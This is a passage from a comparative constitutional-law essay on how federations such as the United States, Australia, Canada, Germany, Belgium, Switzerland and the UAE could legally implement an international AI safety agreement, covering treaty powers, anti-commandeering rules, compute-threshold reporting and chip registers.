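In the most recent major case, Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had fathered a child with her friend Myrlinda Haynes. Bond spread toxic chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times, and Haynes suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison. Bond argued that Congress could not use a treaty to punish an ordinary assault.

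All nine justices ruled for Bond in 2014, but they gave different reasons. Roberts, writing for six, avoided the treaty question and held that the statute did not cover what he called "a purely local crime". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, the Court reasoned that the convention did not require such a sweeping criminal law, and that Congress would have had to show more clearly that it meant to intrude this far on the states. An AI statute meant to cover small clusters or state universities should therefore name them.

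Justices Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito thought that the statute did cover Bond's conduct, so they had to decide whether it was constitutional. Scalia, joined by Thomas, argued that Holmes had misread the Necessary and Proper Clause. In Scalia's view, the clause lets Congress help the president make treaties, for example by paying diplomats, but Congress must use its other powers to implement them. Otherwise, Scalia warned, the government could get around a ruling against a federal ban on guns near schools by signing a treaty with Latvia on the subject.

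Thomas, in an opinion that Scalia joined and Alito mostly joined, would have limited treaties themselves, letting the government use them to arrange dealings with other nations but not to regulate purely domestic affairs. Alito separately proposed that treaties must address matters of "legitimate international concern". A general ban on chemical weapons would pass that test, but a duty to punish conduct like Bond's would not.

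These opinions did not change the law, and *Missouri v. Holland* remains binding. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* counts only three justices who supported court-enforceable limits on the treaty power, and two who supported Scalia's reading of the Necessary and Proper Clause. However, four of the nine justices who decided *Bond* had left the Court by 2022, and a challenge to an AI treaty would give their successors a chance to take up the question Roberts avoided.

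### The scholarly dispute

Curtis Bradley, a law professor, revived the argument for limits in a 1998 article. The appeals court in *Bond* cited that article, as Bradley (2013) recalls in *Bond v. United States and the Treaty Power Debate*. Older treaties mostly governed relations between countries, but many modern ones regulate how a government treats its own people. If a treaty may cover any subject and Congress may then legislate on it, the states have no protected subjects left. Bradley proposed holding treaties to the same federalism limits as ordinary federal statutes.

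Nicholas Quinn Rosenkranz, whose earlier work anticipated Scalia's argument, relies more on the text. Rosenkranz (2014) called Scalia's opinion a masterpiece and argued that the Court should overrule *Missouri v. Holland*, because a treaty cannot increase Congress's legislative power.

David Golove replied to Bradley in *Treaty-Making and the Nation* (2000), a history of the treaty power. In the 1780s several states obstructed British creditors despite the peace treaty that ended the War of Independence, and the national government could not make them comply. Golove argued that the framers responded by giving the nation a complete treaty power, which covers any proper subject of international agreement. The states' protection is the two-thirds vote in the Senate. This history resembles the problem of a province that keeps out inspectors, and it makes the broad view of the treaty power hard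 to dismiss. It is weaker evidence about subjects that nobody negotiated over in 1787.

In *Does Federalism Constrain the Treaty Power?* (2003), Edward Swaine accepted that some protections for the states may apply to treaties, but proposed a compromise in which the national government works around them by obtaining the states' consent through compacts. For AI, the federal government might seek compacts with the few states that have most of the large data centres. *Congress's Limited Power to Enforce Treaties* proposes another compromise, in which Congress may enforce a treaty only as far as compliance requires. On that view, the prosecution of Bond was unconstitutional, partly because state law was already adequate. State law would not be adequate for a national register of training runs, since most states have no reporting law for frontier developers.

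Any test based on subject matter is hard to apply. Thomas conceded that the line between international and domestic matters may not always be obvious, and *Bond Court's Institutional Truce* criticises him for leaving it unexplained. Law & Liberty's *Federalism and the Treaty Power* defends Thomas's limit against Mike Ramsey, who would require only that a subject genuinely concern the countries involved. An AI agreement would easily pass Ramsey's test. Under Thomas's test, supporters would have to show that limits on training resemble arms control, in which each country accepts rules at home in return for the other's restraint. The comparison seems fair for the largest training runs but weaker for a professor's unpublished research.

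### What Congress may not order the states to do

The anti-commandeering rule prohibits Congress from ordering states to legislate or to administer a federal programme. It originates in *New York v. United States* (1992), in which the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress instructed or take ownership of it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court also struck down a requirement that local police check the backgrounds of handgun buyers, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* recounts.

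In 2018 the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to federal laws that prohibit states from changing their own laws. A 1992 statute had barred most states from authorising sports betting, and New Jersey wanted to repeal its ban for casinos and racetracks. The sports leagues that sued to stop the repeal argued that the statute did not order states to do anything. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Assn*, the majority held that this did not matter, because Congress has no power to issue orders directly to the states, either to pass a law or to keep one.

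Under these cases, Congress could not implement an AI agreement by telling the Texas legislature to license frontier developers or by making county sheriffs guard inspectors at a data centre. Congress also could not stop California from repealing its incident-reporting law, even if the United States relied on that law to meet a treaty duty.

Congress could still regulate developers directly through federal officials. It could also let a state run its own scheme if the scheme meets federal standards, and have a federal agency run one in other states, as it does under the Clean Air Act. State judges must apply valid federal law. State universities that own chips would have to register them if the same rule covered private owners, because in *Reno v. Condon* (2000) the Court upheld a privacy law that regulated states as owners of databases. In *Printz*, the Court left open whether Congress may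 require state officials merely to supply information, so an order to California to forward its incident reports might be constitutional.

The Supreme Court has not settled whether the anti-commandeering rule applies when Congress carries out a treaty. The government could argue that *Missouri v. Holland* removes the Tenth Amendment as an obstacle, and the consular treaty at issue in *LaGrand* already places duties on local police. But the current Court has enforced the rule strictly, so a careful drafter would assume it applies to treaties too.

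The rule also affects federal bans on state AI laws. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) accepts that the moratorium the Senate removed from the 2025 budget bill did not order states to act, but argues that suspending state powers without putting federal rules in their place raises the same constitutional concern. This argument probably overstates the difficulty. The *Murphy* majority distinguished commandeering from pre-emption, which is valid if the federal law uses one of Congress's powers and is best read as regulating private parties. It approved an airline law worded as a prohibition on states because the law gave airlines a right to operate free of state rules. The same defence could apply to the moratorium, though the airline law at least left some federal rules in place.

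The same objection arose in June 2026, after two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) described the draft as a nationwide regulatory framework. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to Congress that it would override state laws on AI development without replacing them, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). A treaty statute would be easier to defend in court on this point, since it would impose federal duties on developers.

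### The commerce power

Congress may also regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations, and this power may be enough for most of an AI agreement. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) the Supreme Court upheld a limit on wheat that an Ohio farmer grew largely for use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) it applied similar reasoning to home-grown marijuana. Training a frontier model is a much clearer case because the developer buys chips made in Taiwan, raises money nationally and sells access around the world.

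The main limits concern non-economic activity. In 1995 the Court struck down the ban on guns near schools that Scalia later used as his example. A university group that trained a model without selling anything might argue that its work was also non-economic. But *Raich* lets Congress regulate local, non-commercial activity if leaving it out would undermine a wider scheme. Exempting universities would leave a large gap in a register of chips, so Congress would have a good argument for including them.

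If courts accepted this reasoning, Scalia's view of the treaty power would make little difference, because he would still let Congress implement treaties under its other powers. In *Bond*, the government dropped its commerce argument before the case reached the Supreme Court, so it had to defend the statute on the treaty power alone. Lawyers drafting an AI statute would be wise to invoke both the commerce and treaty powers from the start.

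Congress has used little of this power so far. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) found no significant federal AI legislation, although 38 states adopted AI laws in 2025. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state laws on AI developers' liability and to avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Under that approach, an existing department would have to write and update the technical rules that an AI agreement would need.

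### Executive agreements

The US president can also bind the country without a two-thirds Senate vote. American law uses the word "treaty" only for agreements that go to the Senate for that vote, but international law applies it to any binding written agreement between countries. The president can make an agreement that both houses of Congress authorise or approve by ordinary majorities, as they did with the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. In a narrower range of cases, the president can act alone.

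An agreement approved by both houses of Congress would suit AI well if the commerce power covers its contents. It needs no supermajority beyond the 60 votes that the Senate usually requires to end debate, and one bill can both approve the agreement and create an agency and penalties to carry it out. Its legal basis would be weaker if the duties went beyond Congress's ordinary powers, because *Missouri v. Holland* concerned a treaty approved by the Senate, and a court might refuse to extend the ruling to other kinds of agreement.

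An agreement that the president makes alone can sometimes override state law. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court set aside a California statute that required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. The statute conflicted with agreements in which the president had arranged for a German foundation and similar bodies to handle claims on such policies. A presidential agreement could, in principle, override California's AI disclosure law in the same way. But Roberts stressed in *Medellín* that the Court had allowed this for a narrow group of agreements, which settle civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or nationals and rest on a long practice that Congress had accepted. There is no comparable practice for inspecting data centres.

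A federal arms control statute also forbids the president to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. This rule could cover an agreement that capped military AI systems. In 1954 the Senate came within one vote of proposing a constitutional amendment that would have given international agreements other than treaties domestic effect only if Congress passed a law. That vote suggests that a president who tried to regulate AI alone would face strong opposition.

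### Australia's external affairs power

Australia's national government can ratify a treaty without a parliamentary vote, although it normally presents the text to Parliament for 15 or 20 sitting days first. To put a treaty into domestic law, Parliament relies on its constitutional power over "external affairs", which the High Court has interpreted broadly.

The leading case, *Commonwealth v Tasmania* (1983), concerned a dam that Tasmania's public electricity utility had begun to build on the Gordon River, in a wilderness area on the World Heritage List. The national government passed a law to protect the area from the dam, relying partly on the World Heritage Convention. Tasmania argued that the law intruded on a state matter. The High Court upheld the central part of the law by four votes to three, and work on the dam stopped. The court held that Parliament may carry out a treaty duty whatever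 its subject. Chief Justice Harry Gibbs warned in dissent that, since governments can make treaties about almost anything, this would leave no state subject safe from national legislation.

The power has limits, and in the dam case the court struck down provisions that went further than protecting the site required. The court stated the test more fully in *Victoria v Commonwealth* (1996), a challenge by three states to a law that used labour treaties to set minimum wages and restrict dismissals. A treaty must describe what its parties are to do specifically enough to direct their general course of action. The law must then be reasonably capable of being considered "appropriate and adapted" to implementing the treaty. Parliament may implement a treaty in part, but not in a way that contradicts the rest. The court struck down a rule against "harsh, unjust or unreasonable" dismissals because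 it went beyond what the labour convention required.

The High Court also prevents Parliament from singling out states for special burdens or interfering with their ability to govern, for example by dictating whom they employ in senior posts. It has not decided whether Parliament can impose duties on state officials without the state's consent, so an Australian AI statute would be legally safest if national officials enforced it.

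### India and Malaysia

Article 253 of India's constitution gives Parliament the broadest power of the four. Parliament may legislate for any part of the country to implement a treaty or a decision made at an international conference, even on subjects the constitution otherwise reserves to the states. Parliament cited the 1972 United Nations conference on the environment in Stockholm in its Air Act of 1981 and its Environment (Protection) Act of 1986. Neither law depended on a binding treaty, so an AI summit declaration might be enough to support a national statute.

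India also has no anti-commandeering rule. Under Article 258, Parliament can impose duties on state officials, and the national government pays the extra cost. The national government can also direct the states to comply with national laws. But neither power gives the states skilled staff. The state pollution boards that enforce India's environmental laws have long had many vacant posts, and state police would face similar staffing problems in enforcing an AI inspection law.

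Malaysia matters to AI chiefly because of Johor, the state next to Singapore, where companies have built many large data centres. The constitution assigns land and local government to the states, and Johor set up its own committee in 2024 to vet data-centre applications. However, Article 76 lets the federal Parliament legislate on state subjects to implement a treaty or a decision of an international organisation to which Malaysia belongs. Parliament may not use this power over Islamic law, Malay custom, or native law and custom in the Borneo states of Sabah and Sarawak, but these exceptions would hardly affect AI.

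The other, more practical limit is that the government must consult any state concerned before it introduces the bill. Johor could not veto an AI law, but it could use the consultation to ask for money, delay or a say in where inspected sites go. The federal government could skip the consultation for duties that already fall under its own powers, such as trade and policing. In July 2025, for instance, it began requiring permits for exports of American-made AI chips.

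### One duty under American and Australian rules

Suppose an agreement required each party to make anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP report it to a national agency 30 days in advance. This simplified version of the MIRI draft's rule would cover many universities as well as companies.

In the United States, the president would first choose between a treaty, which needs 67 Senate votes if every senator votes, and an agreement that both houses approve by majority. Either would need a statute, because a promise to "make" people report places a duty only on governments. Congress should pass the statute before ratification, because the MIRI draft allows only 120 days for registering chips, and Congress took about 18 months after the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention to pass the implementing law.

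The statute would rest mainly on the commerce power, and also on the treaty power if the Senate had approved a treaty. It would state the threshold and explicitly cover universities, so that no judge could use the reasoning in *Bond* to exclude them. It would place the duty on whoever trains the model, treating state universities the same as companies, and would require nothing of state legislatures or police. Companies would report to a federal agency, and federal prosecutors would enforce the duty in federal court.

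A president could begin sooner under existing law. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial capacity for national defence, to order developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Other countries would therefore be right to ask for a new statute, which a later president could not revoke alone. The statute could leave California's reporting requirement in place, since a company can file both reports. If Congress preferred a single report, it should give developers a right to file only the federal one, because *Murphy* makes it legally riskier to order California to drop its requirement.

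In Australia, the government would follow its usual practice of signing the agreement, presenting it to Parliament and passing the statute before ratifying, so the deadline would begin only after the law was ready. A threshold of 10²² FLOP is specific enough to support a law under the external affairs power, unlike a general promise to cooperate on AI safety. Parliament could also regulate companies under its corporations power, which the High Court read very broadly in 2006. The treaty would matter most for regulating universities and individuals that the corporations power might not cover.

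The statute's content would then have to match the agreement. A duty to report training runs above the threshold would be appropriate and adapted to implementing the agreement, while a licence for every business that uses AI would need the corporations power or some other basis. To allow for emergency changes, the Australian law should refer to the agreement's current threshold. The statute would prevail over a conflicting state law under section 109 of the constitution. The bill would need only ordinary majorities in both houses, though the government often has to negotiate for votes in the Senate.

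## Federations where constituent units keep the power to implement

Canada's national government, like Australia's, can ratify a treaty without a parliamentary vote. But ratification gives the Canadian Parliament no new power to legislate, so if the treaty concerns a provincial subject, only the provinces can pass the laws to implement it. Germany and Belgium protect their constituent units by requiring the units' consent before the country is bound. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates give the national government more power over treaties but rely on their cantons and emirates for much of the implementation.

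### The Labour Conventions case

In 1935 Canada ratified three International Labour Organization conventions, on working hours in industry, weekly rest and minimum wages, and Parliament passed three statutes to implement them. As Wanczycki recounts in *Les aspects constitutionnels de la ratification des conventions de l'O.I.T.* (1969), the statutes regulated "property and civil rights", which the 1867 constitution assigns to the provinces. A newly elected government asked the courts whether the statutes were valid. The Supreme Court of Canada split evenly, and the case went to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court.

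The federal government relied first on section 132 of the constitution, which lets Parliament perform Canada's obligations under treaties between the British Empire and foreign countries. That argument had succeeded in 1932 for an aviation treaty. In January 1937 the judges rejected it for the labour conventions, because Canada had ratified them by its own choice as an independent member of the international community. They accepted that nobody in 1867 had expected Canada to make treaties, but refused to extend the section to cover treaties it made itself. Canada's independence therefore left Parliament with less power to implement treaties than it had when Canada was bound as part of the Empire.

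The government also relied on Parliament's general power to make laws for the "peace, order and good government" of Canada. This power covers only matters that the constitution does not assign to the provinces. The judges accepted that an extraordinary danger, such as an epidemic, might justify an exception, but they did not consider the working conditions of 1935 comparable.

Lord Atkin, who wrote the judgment, held that the national government could make a treaty, but that the power to carry it out depended on the treaty's subject. In deciding which legislature had that power, there was "no such thing as treaty legislation as such". Otherwise the national government could acquire any provincial power by making a treaty on the subject. Atkin added that the national and provincial legislatures together had all the powers needed, so they would have to cooperate.

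The ruling left the ratifications in force, so Canada was bound by treaties that its Parliament could not carry out. Canada chose not to withdraw and hoped the provinces would act. The provinces largely complied on weekly rest and minimum wages, but Canada still did not fully comply with the convention on working hours when Wanczycki wrote, more than thirty years after the case.

Many Canadian lawyers have criticised the ruling. Lord Wright, one of the judges who heard the appeal, wrote in 1955 that he disagreed with it, and Chief Justice Bora Laskin suggested in 1977 that the Supreme Court might reconsider it. Chepfins's *The Negotiations, Ratifications, and Implementation of Treaties in Canada and Australia* calls implementation by far the most controversial and troublesome part of the treaty problem in both countries. More recently, the lawyer H. Scott Fairley has proposed loosening one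 of the court's tests to strengthen federal power over foreign affairs, according to the Asper Centre's *Federal government needs a stronger foreign affairs power, H. Scott Fairley argues*.

The critics are right that the ruling makes Canada's promises less reliable. Atkin's worry was also reasonable, and Australia's Chief Justice later shared it in his dissent in the Tasmanian dam case. Canada's Supreme Court has stayed with Atkin, repeating in 2021 that Parliament has no separate power to implement treaties, so a federal AI statute would need another constitutional basis.

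### Criminal law and trade

*Criminal Law Power* (Centre for Constitutional Studies, 2024) describes Canada's federal power over criminal law as "notably broad". A law generally qualifies if it prohibits something, attaches a penalty and serves a purpose such as public safety or health. In 2000 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a national system of gun licensing and registration on this basis. The ruling is encouraging for a register of AI chips, which would also apply mostly to law-abiding owners.

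The court was less generous to the federal government in 2010, when it considered a statute on assisted reproduction. It upheld bans on practices such as human cloning but struck down the licensing rules for clinics and researchers. Four judges thought those rules mainly regulated a beneficial medical practice, which was a provincial matter. Frontier AI falls somewhere between firearms and assisted reproduction. The government would have to present an AI licence as an exception to a ban on dangerous training, and it would be wise to put the ban in the statute.

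Canada's earlier AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, relied on criminal law and on the federal power over international and interprovincial trade. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute doubted that criminal law could support a bill that left so much to regulations and officials' discretion, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act is currently in the committee stage*. An agreement whose thresholds could change at short notice would face a similar objection.

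The trade power clearly covers imports, so Parliament could require importers to report every advanced chip that enters the country. It gives Parliament less power over what a company does with its chips inside one province. Parliament may also regulate trade in general, and the Toronto researchers thought this would give an AI law more room. But in a 1989 case the Supreme Court listed five signs that a law is a valid regulation of general trade, and one is that it concerns trade as a whole, not a single industry. Licensing a handful of AI developers looks like regulating a single industry. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute's *The Single Market Myth* (2026) likewise warns that the trade power is not a general licence to impose a national economic code.

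Two Supreme Court of Canada cases on financial markets suggest a compromise. In 2011 the court rejected a federal statute that would have regulated all securities trading. In 2018 it approved a cooperative plan in which the provinces would keep everyday regulation and a narrower federal law would deal with risks to the whole financial system. A federal AI law confined to catastrophic risks would resemble the 2018 plan.

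Canada's Parliament also has an unusual power to declare that a local facility is "for the general advantage of Canada", which places it under federal jurisdiction. Parliament has used this power for nuclear plants. A similar declaration for the largest data centres would give federal inspectors a firm legal basis, but Parliament has rarely used the power in recent decades, and provinces would resent its return.

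### The carbon-pricing references

The national-concern doctrine is the most promising basis for a licensing law. It lets Parliament use its general power to legislate permanently on inherently national matters. The most important recent case concerned a 2018 statute that put a price on greenhouse gas emissions, partly to carry out the Paris Agreement. Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta asked their appeal courts whether the statute was valid, and only Alberta's court found it invalid.

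The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the federal statute by six votes to three in *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021). Justice Suzanne Côté, dissenting, agreed that the matter could be of national concern but found the statute unconstitutional as drafted. The other two dissenters, Justices Russell Brown and Malcolm Rowe, rejected federal authority altogether.

Under the majority's test, the federal government must first show, with evidence, that the matter is important enough to the whole country to deserve consideration. The matter must also be specific and different in kind from provincial matters. An international agreement may help to show this but does not settle the question. How much weight a treaty should have is "constitutionally fraught", according to *POGG and Treaties*, an article written before the ruling.

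The government must then show that the provinces cannot deal with the matter themselves, which requires meeting three conditions. The provinces, even acting together, must lack the constitutional power to pass such a law; leaving out one province must endanger the scheme elsewhere; and one province's failure to deal with the matter must have grave consequences outside its borders. A serious risk of future harm is enough, but extra cost or inefficiency is not. Finally, the court weighs the intrusion on provincial autonomy against the harm that would follow if Parliament could not act.

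The statute passed partly because it set only a minimum. The federal price applied only where the cabinet found a province's own pricing too weak, so provinces with strict enough systems could keep them. The statute also made emitters pay but left them to decide how to respond.

### The Impact Assessment Act reference

Two years later the federal government lost a similar argument. Its 2019 Impact Assessment Act let federal officials review large projects, such as mines, for their effects on the environment, health and society, and decide whether those effects were in the public interest. In *Reference re Impact Assessment Act* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada held by five votes to two that the main part of the scheme was unconstitutional. It upheld only the rules for projects that federal authorities carry out or finance on federal land or abroad.

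The majority held that where Parliament does not control an activity, it may regulate only the federal aspects, such as harm to fisheries. The Act required officials to consider a long list of factors, many unrelated to federal powers, and did not explain how those factors should lead to a decision. Officials could therefore end up judging whether a whole mine was a good idea. The majority also found that the Act defined federal effects too broadly, for instance by allowing officials to act because a project emitted greenhouse gases that crossed a border (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2023). The two dissenters would have upheld the whole Act and trusted officials to apply it within constitutional limits.

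### A Canadian licence for frontier developers

Suppose that Canada joined an AI safety agreement and Parliament required a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. The federal government should define the law's subject as narrowly as possible, for example as minimum national safety standards for the largest training runs. "Artificial intelligence" would be too broad, since provinces already regulate its use in hospitals, schools and workplaces. The computing used in a training run can at least be measured, as emissions can.

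The argument that the provinces cannot deal with the matter alone looks strong. Each province could pass its own licensing law, but none could stop another from repealing its own, and a similar problem helped persuade the majority in the carbon case. Developers could move to the most lenient province, and a dangerous model trained there could do harm anywhere in the country.

The federal government would find it harder to prove that AI is a grave threat. In the carbon case, every party, including the provinces that sued, accepted that climate change was one. Experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and an unwilling province could call some of them as witnesses. A licence is also more intrusive than a price because the government can refuse to grant it, though very few companies would need one.

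Given the 2023 ruling, Parliament should let the regulator refuse a licence only because of a serious risk to people outside the province. If it could also consider jobs, water use or the local electricity supply, it would be deciding whether the province should have a data centre at all.

With these limits, a licensing law would probably survive, and the government could also defend it as criminal law. A register of every cluster with more than 16 advanced chips, as in the MIRI draft, would be much harder to justify, because the government would struggle to show that each small cluster posed a grave risk to other provinces. Parliament might still defend the register as criminal law, citing the gun registry as a precedent.

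Canada's Parliament has not yet tried anything similar. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly" and to have protocols for crises such as threats of suicide, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). These rules concern what chatbots tell their users, so they would not limit training.

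### Quebec's claim to act abroad

Quebec goes further than other provinces by claiming a right to make its own agreements with foreign governments. In April 1965 Paul Gérin-Lajoie, then its deputy premier and education minister, told foreign consuls in Montreal that the province should negotiate and sign agreements on the subjects it controls at home. Every Quebec government since has followed this position, known as the Gérin-Lajoie doctrine, and the province has signed several hundred agreements. The federal government maintains that only it can conclude treaties for Canada, but it has usually tolerated Quebec's agreements.

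The claim worried some observers from the start. Wildhaber reported in *Distribution of Powers Between Federal Government and Member Units* that some people considered the claim an internal Canadian matter, while others feared that a special status for Quebec would eventually break up the country.

The doctrine could be useful for an AI agreement. Quebec often declares by decree that it considers itself bound by a treaty Canada has joined. If it did so for an AI agreement, its ministries and public utility would have a political commitment to help inspectors, which a federal statute could not easily create. But Quebec would expect a place in the negotiations in return, and it could decline to make the declaration.

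### Germany

Article 32 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, makes the federal government responsible for foreign relations but lets the states (Länder) conclude treaties on subjects they legislate on, if the federal government consents. Article 59 requires a federal statute for treaties that concern the country's political relations or subjects of federal legislation. Neither article settles whether the federal government may also conclude treaties on subjects that belong to the Länder alone, such as schools.

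West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed part of this problem in March 1957. A 1933 treaty with the Vatican, the Concordat, guaranteed Catholic schools. In 1954 Lower Saxony passed a law that made schools for children of all Christian denominations the norm, and the federal government sued, arguing that the Land had to respect the treaty. The court held that the Concordat still bound West Germany internationally, but that the Länder had no constitutional duty to the federal government to follow the treaty's rules on schools. This left the federal government answerable to the Vatican for laws it could not change, a position much like Canada's after 1937.

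The two sides compromised in the Lindau Agreement of November 1957. The Länder accepted that the federal government could conclude treaties on subjects under their exclusive authority. In return, the federal government promised to involve them early in negotiations and to obtain their consent before such a treaty became binding. Both sides kept their own views of what the Basic Law required. The Länder set up a permanent treaty commission of officials from their offices in the capital, which examines drafts and advises the Land governments on whether to consent.

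Lawyers still dispute the legal status of Germany's Lindau Agreement, but governments have followed it for nearly seventy years. It lets a federal negotiator consult one body instead of sixteen, and the Länder agree to a treaty before they are asked to implement it. But any Land can delay a treaty by withholding its consent. A year's delay has done little harm to cultural agreements, but it could be serious for limits on AI training.

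European Union law would reduce the role of the Länder in an AI agreement. The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state, and when an international agreement could affect common EU rules, the EU alone may conclude it. For example, the EU signed the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, and Germany did not sign separately. The Länder can influence such an agreement through the Bundesrat, which helps form Germany's position in Brussels. Once the agreement binds the EU, the Länder have to comply.

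The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, so if governments treated an AI agreement as arms control, Germany might have to join in its own right. The federal legislature could then pass laws on defence and exports, but the Länder would still control most policing and the universities. Parts of the agreement might therefore need their consent under the Lindau procedure.

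Germany's federal government has more freedom when it carries out a promise through its own institutions. In June 2026 its National Security Council decided to set up an AI Security Institute, following a commitment Germany made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute is meant to provide technical expertise and support risk assessment. Inspectors with a right of entry would need much more cooperation from the Länder.

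### Belgium

Belgium gives its constituent units the strongest position. Its three regions control matters such as land use and the local economy, and its three language communities control education and culture. They gained the power to make treaties in 1993. Belgians call a treaty that covers both federal subjects and theirs a mixed treaty. Under a 1994 agreement between the governments, a joint committee decides whether a treaty is mixed, and Belgium can ratify a mixed treaty only after every parliament concerned has assented. These can include the federal parliament and five others, as well as the assemblies that handle community matters in Brussels.

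The best-known dispute concerned the EU's trade agreement with Canada, which negotiators had completed in 2014. All EU member states had to sign it, and Belgium's federal government could not do so without the consent of its regions. On 14 October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a region of about 3.6 million people, voted 46 to 16 to refuse consent. Its main objections concerned farming and the special courts in which foreign investors could sue governments. The EU and Canada had to call off a signing ceremony planned for 27 October.

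The Belgian governments reached a compromise that day, and the EU and Canada signed on 30 October. Wallonia had obtained assurances about how the agreement would work and a promise that Belgium would ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the investor courts were lawful. The Court ruled in 2019 that they were. Most of the agreement has applied provisionally since September 2017, so the Walloon vote delayed it by only a few days, but the investor courts cannot start work until every member state has ratified.

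In Belgium, an AI agreement could easily be a mixed treaty, which the parliaments of the affected regions must also approve. Imec, a leading chip research centre in Leuven, Flanders, receives much of its public funding from the Flemish government. The MIRI draft would restrict research on more efficient AI chips, and the Flemish parliament would want to know how that would affect imec before it assented. The federal government could not simply overrule it. If a region fails to carry out a treaty, the federal government can generally step in only after an international court has found Belgium in breach, which would be far too late for an inspection.

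### Switzerland

The Swiss federal government can make treaties even on subjects that belong to the cantons. The constitution requires it to consult them first, to give their views particular weight when a treaty affects their powers, and to let them take part in the negotiations where appropriate. Cantons may also make treaties on their own subjects if these do not conflict with federal law or the interests of other cantons. The cantonal governments coordinate through a joint conference, which can adopt a common position when 18 of the 26 agree.

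Swiss cantons cannot veto most treaties, but they carry out much of the resulting law. An important treaty goes to a referendum if 50,000 citizens or eight cantons request one within 100 days. Joining a collective security organisation requires a majority of both the voters and the cantons. If an AI safety agreement gave an international agency strong powers to close data centres or order inspections, opponents would probably argue that it needed this double majority.

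Whittington and colleagues note that Switzerland must also decide whether to align its approach to AI with the EU's or pursue one based on its own priorities and those of the cantons. A safety agreement might be easier to apply than a general AI law. The country's main AI supercomputer, Alps, in Lugano, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and belongs to a national centre run by ETH Zurich, a federal university, so federal officials could open it to inspectors without much help from the canton. Inspecting smaller clusters at cantonal universities would require more cooperation from the cantons.

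### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. Its constitution assigns foreign affairs and defence to the federal government and leaves all unlisted powers to the emirates, including control of their natural resources. The federal government must consult an emirate before concluding a treaty that could affect that emirate's special position. Once the treaty is in force, the emirates must take the measures needed to carry it out, including passing local laws.

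Abu Dhabi and Dubai have more influence than the other emirates. The rulers of all seven form the Supreme Council, the highest federal authority, and its major decisions need the support of at least five rulers, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai.

Abu Dhabi is the most important emirate for AI. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced plans for the Emirati company G42 to build an AI campus there with five gigawatts of power capacity. Abu Dhabi's ruler is also the UAE's president, and his brother, the national security adviser, chairs G42. A dispute between the federal government and the emirate over inspections is therefore unlikely. But foreign inspectors would be concerned that the people responsible for enforcing the agreement also had an interest in the site.

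### What consent costs in time

The UAE could probably act fastest, because a few rulers can decide among themselves. But the agreement would depend heavily on those rulers, and probably no independent parliament or province would object publicly if the government stopped complying.

Canada's national government can ratify an agreement quickly, but a court challenge may later cause delay. The Supreme Court ruled on the 2018 carbon-pricing statute in 2021, and its ruling on the Impact Assessment Act took four years. A province could challenge an AI statute in the same way, and other countries would not know whether Canada could keep its promise until the court ruled. The federal government can shorten the wait by referring a draft law to the Supreme Court before ratifying. In the impact assessment case, the court ruled about seven months after the hearing.

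Germany, Belgium and Switzerland do more of the work before ratification. Switzerland's referendum period takes 100 of the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for registering chips. Ratifying after that period would make the deadline easier to meet, but the agreement might have to wait for Switzerland or start without it. Belgium's procedure is the most vulnerable to a single objection, though the Walloon dispute ended within weeks once the other governments offered concessions.

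Early consent helps in these countries because a Land that has approved a treaty is less likely to challenge the law that implements it, and its officials have had time to find staff and money. Consent does not guarantee compliance, since a later government may be less willing to carry out the treaty. Units may also demand concessions in return for consent, as they have in Belgium. The extra months needed to get consent would probably be worthwhile for a register of chips or routine inspections, but emergency changes to training limits would need the units' consent in advance.

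## Treaty clauses written for federations

Negotiators can also allow for a federation's difficulties by putting a federal clause in the treaty. It may require the national government to refer the treaty to its constituent units and report on what those units do. It may let the country join for some units and add others later, or enter a reservation that limits its duties to those its national government can perform. Some treaties make no such allowance and bind a federation in full for every unit.

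### Referring a treaty and reporting on it

The International Labour Organization (ILO), now a United Nations agency, adopts conventions on working conditions. Its 1919 constitution let a federal government with limited power over labour treat a convention as a non-binding recommendation. In 1946 the members replaced that rule with the present, more demanding Article 19(7).

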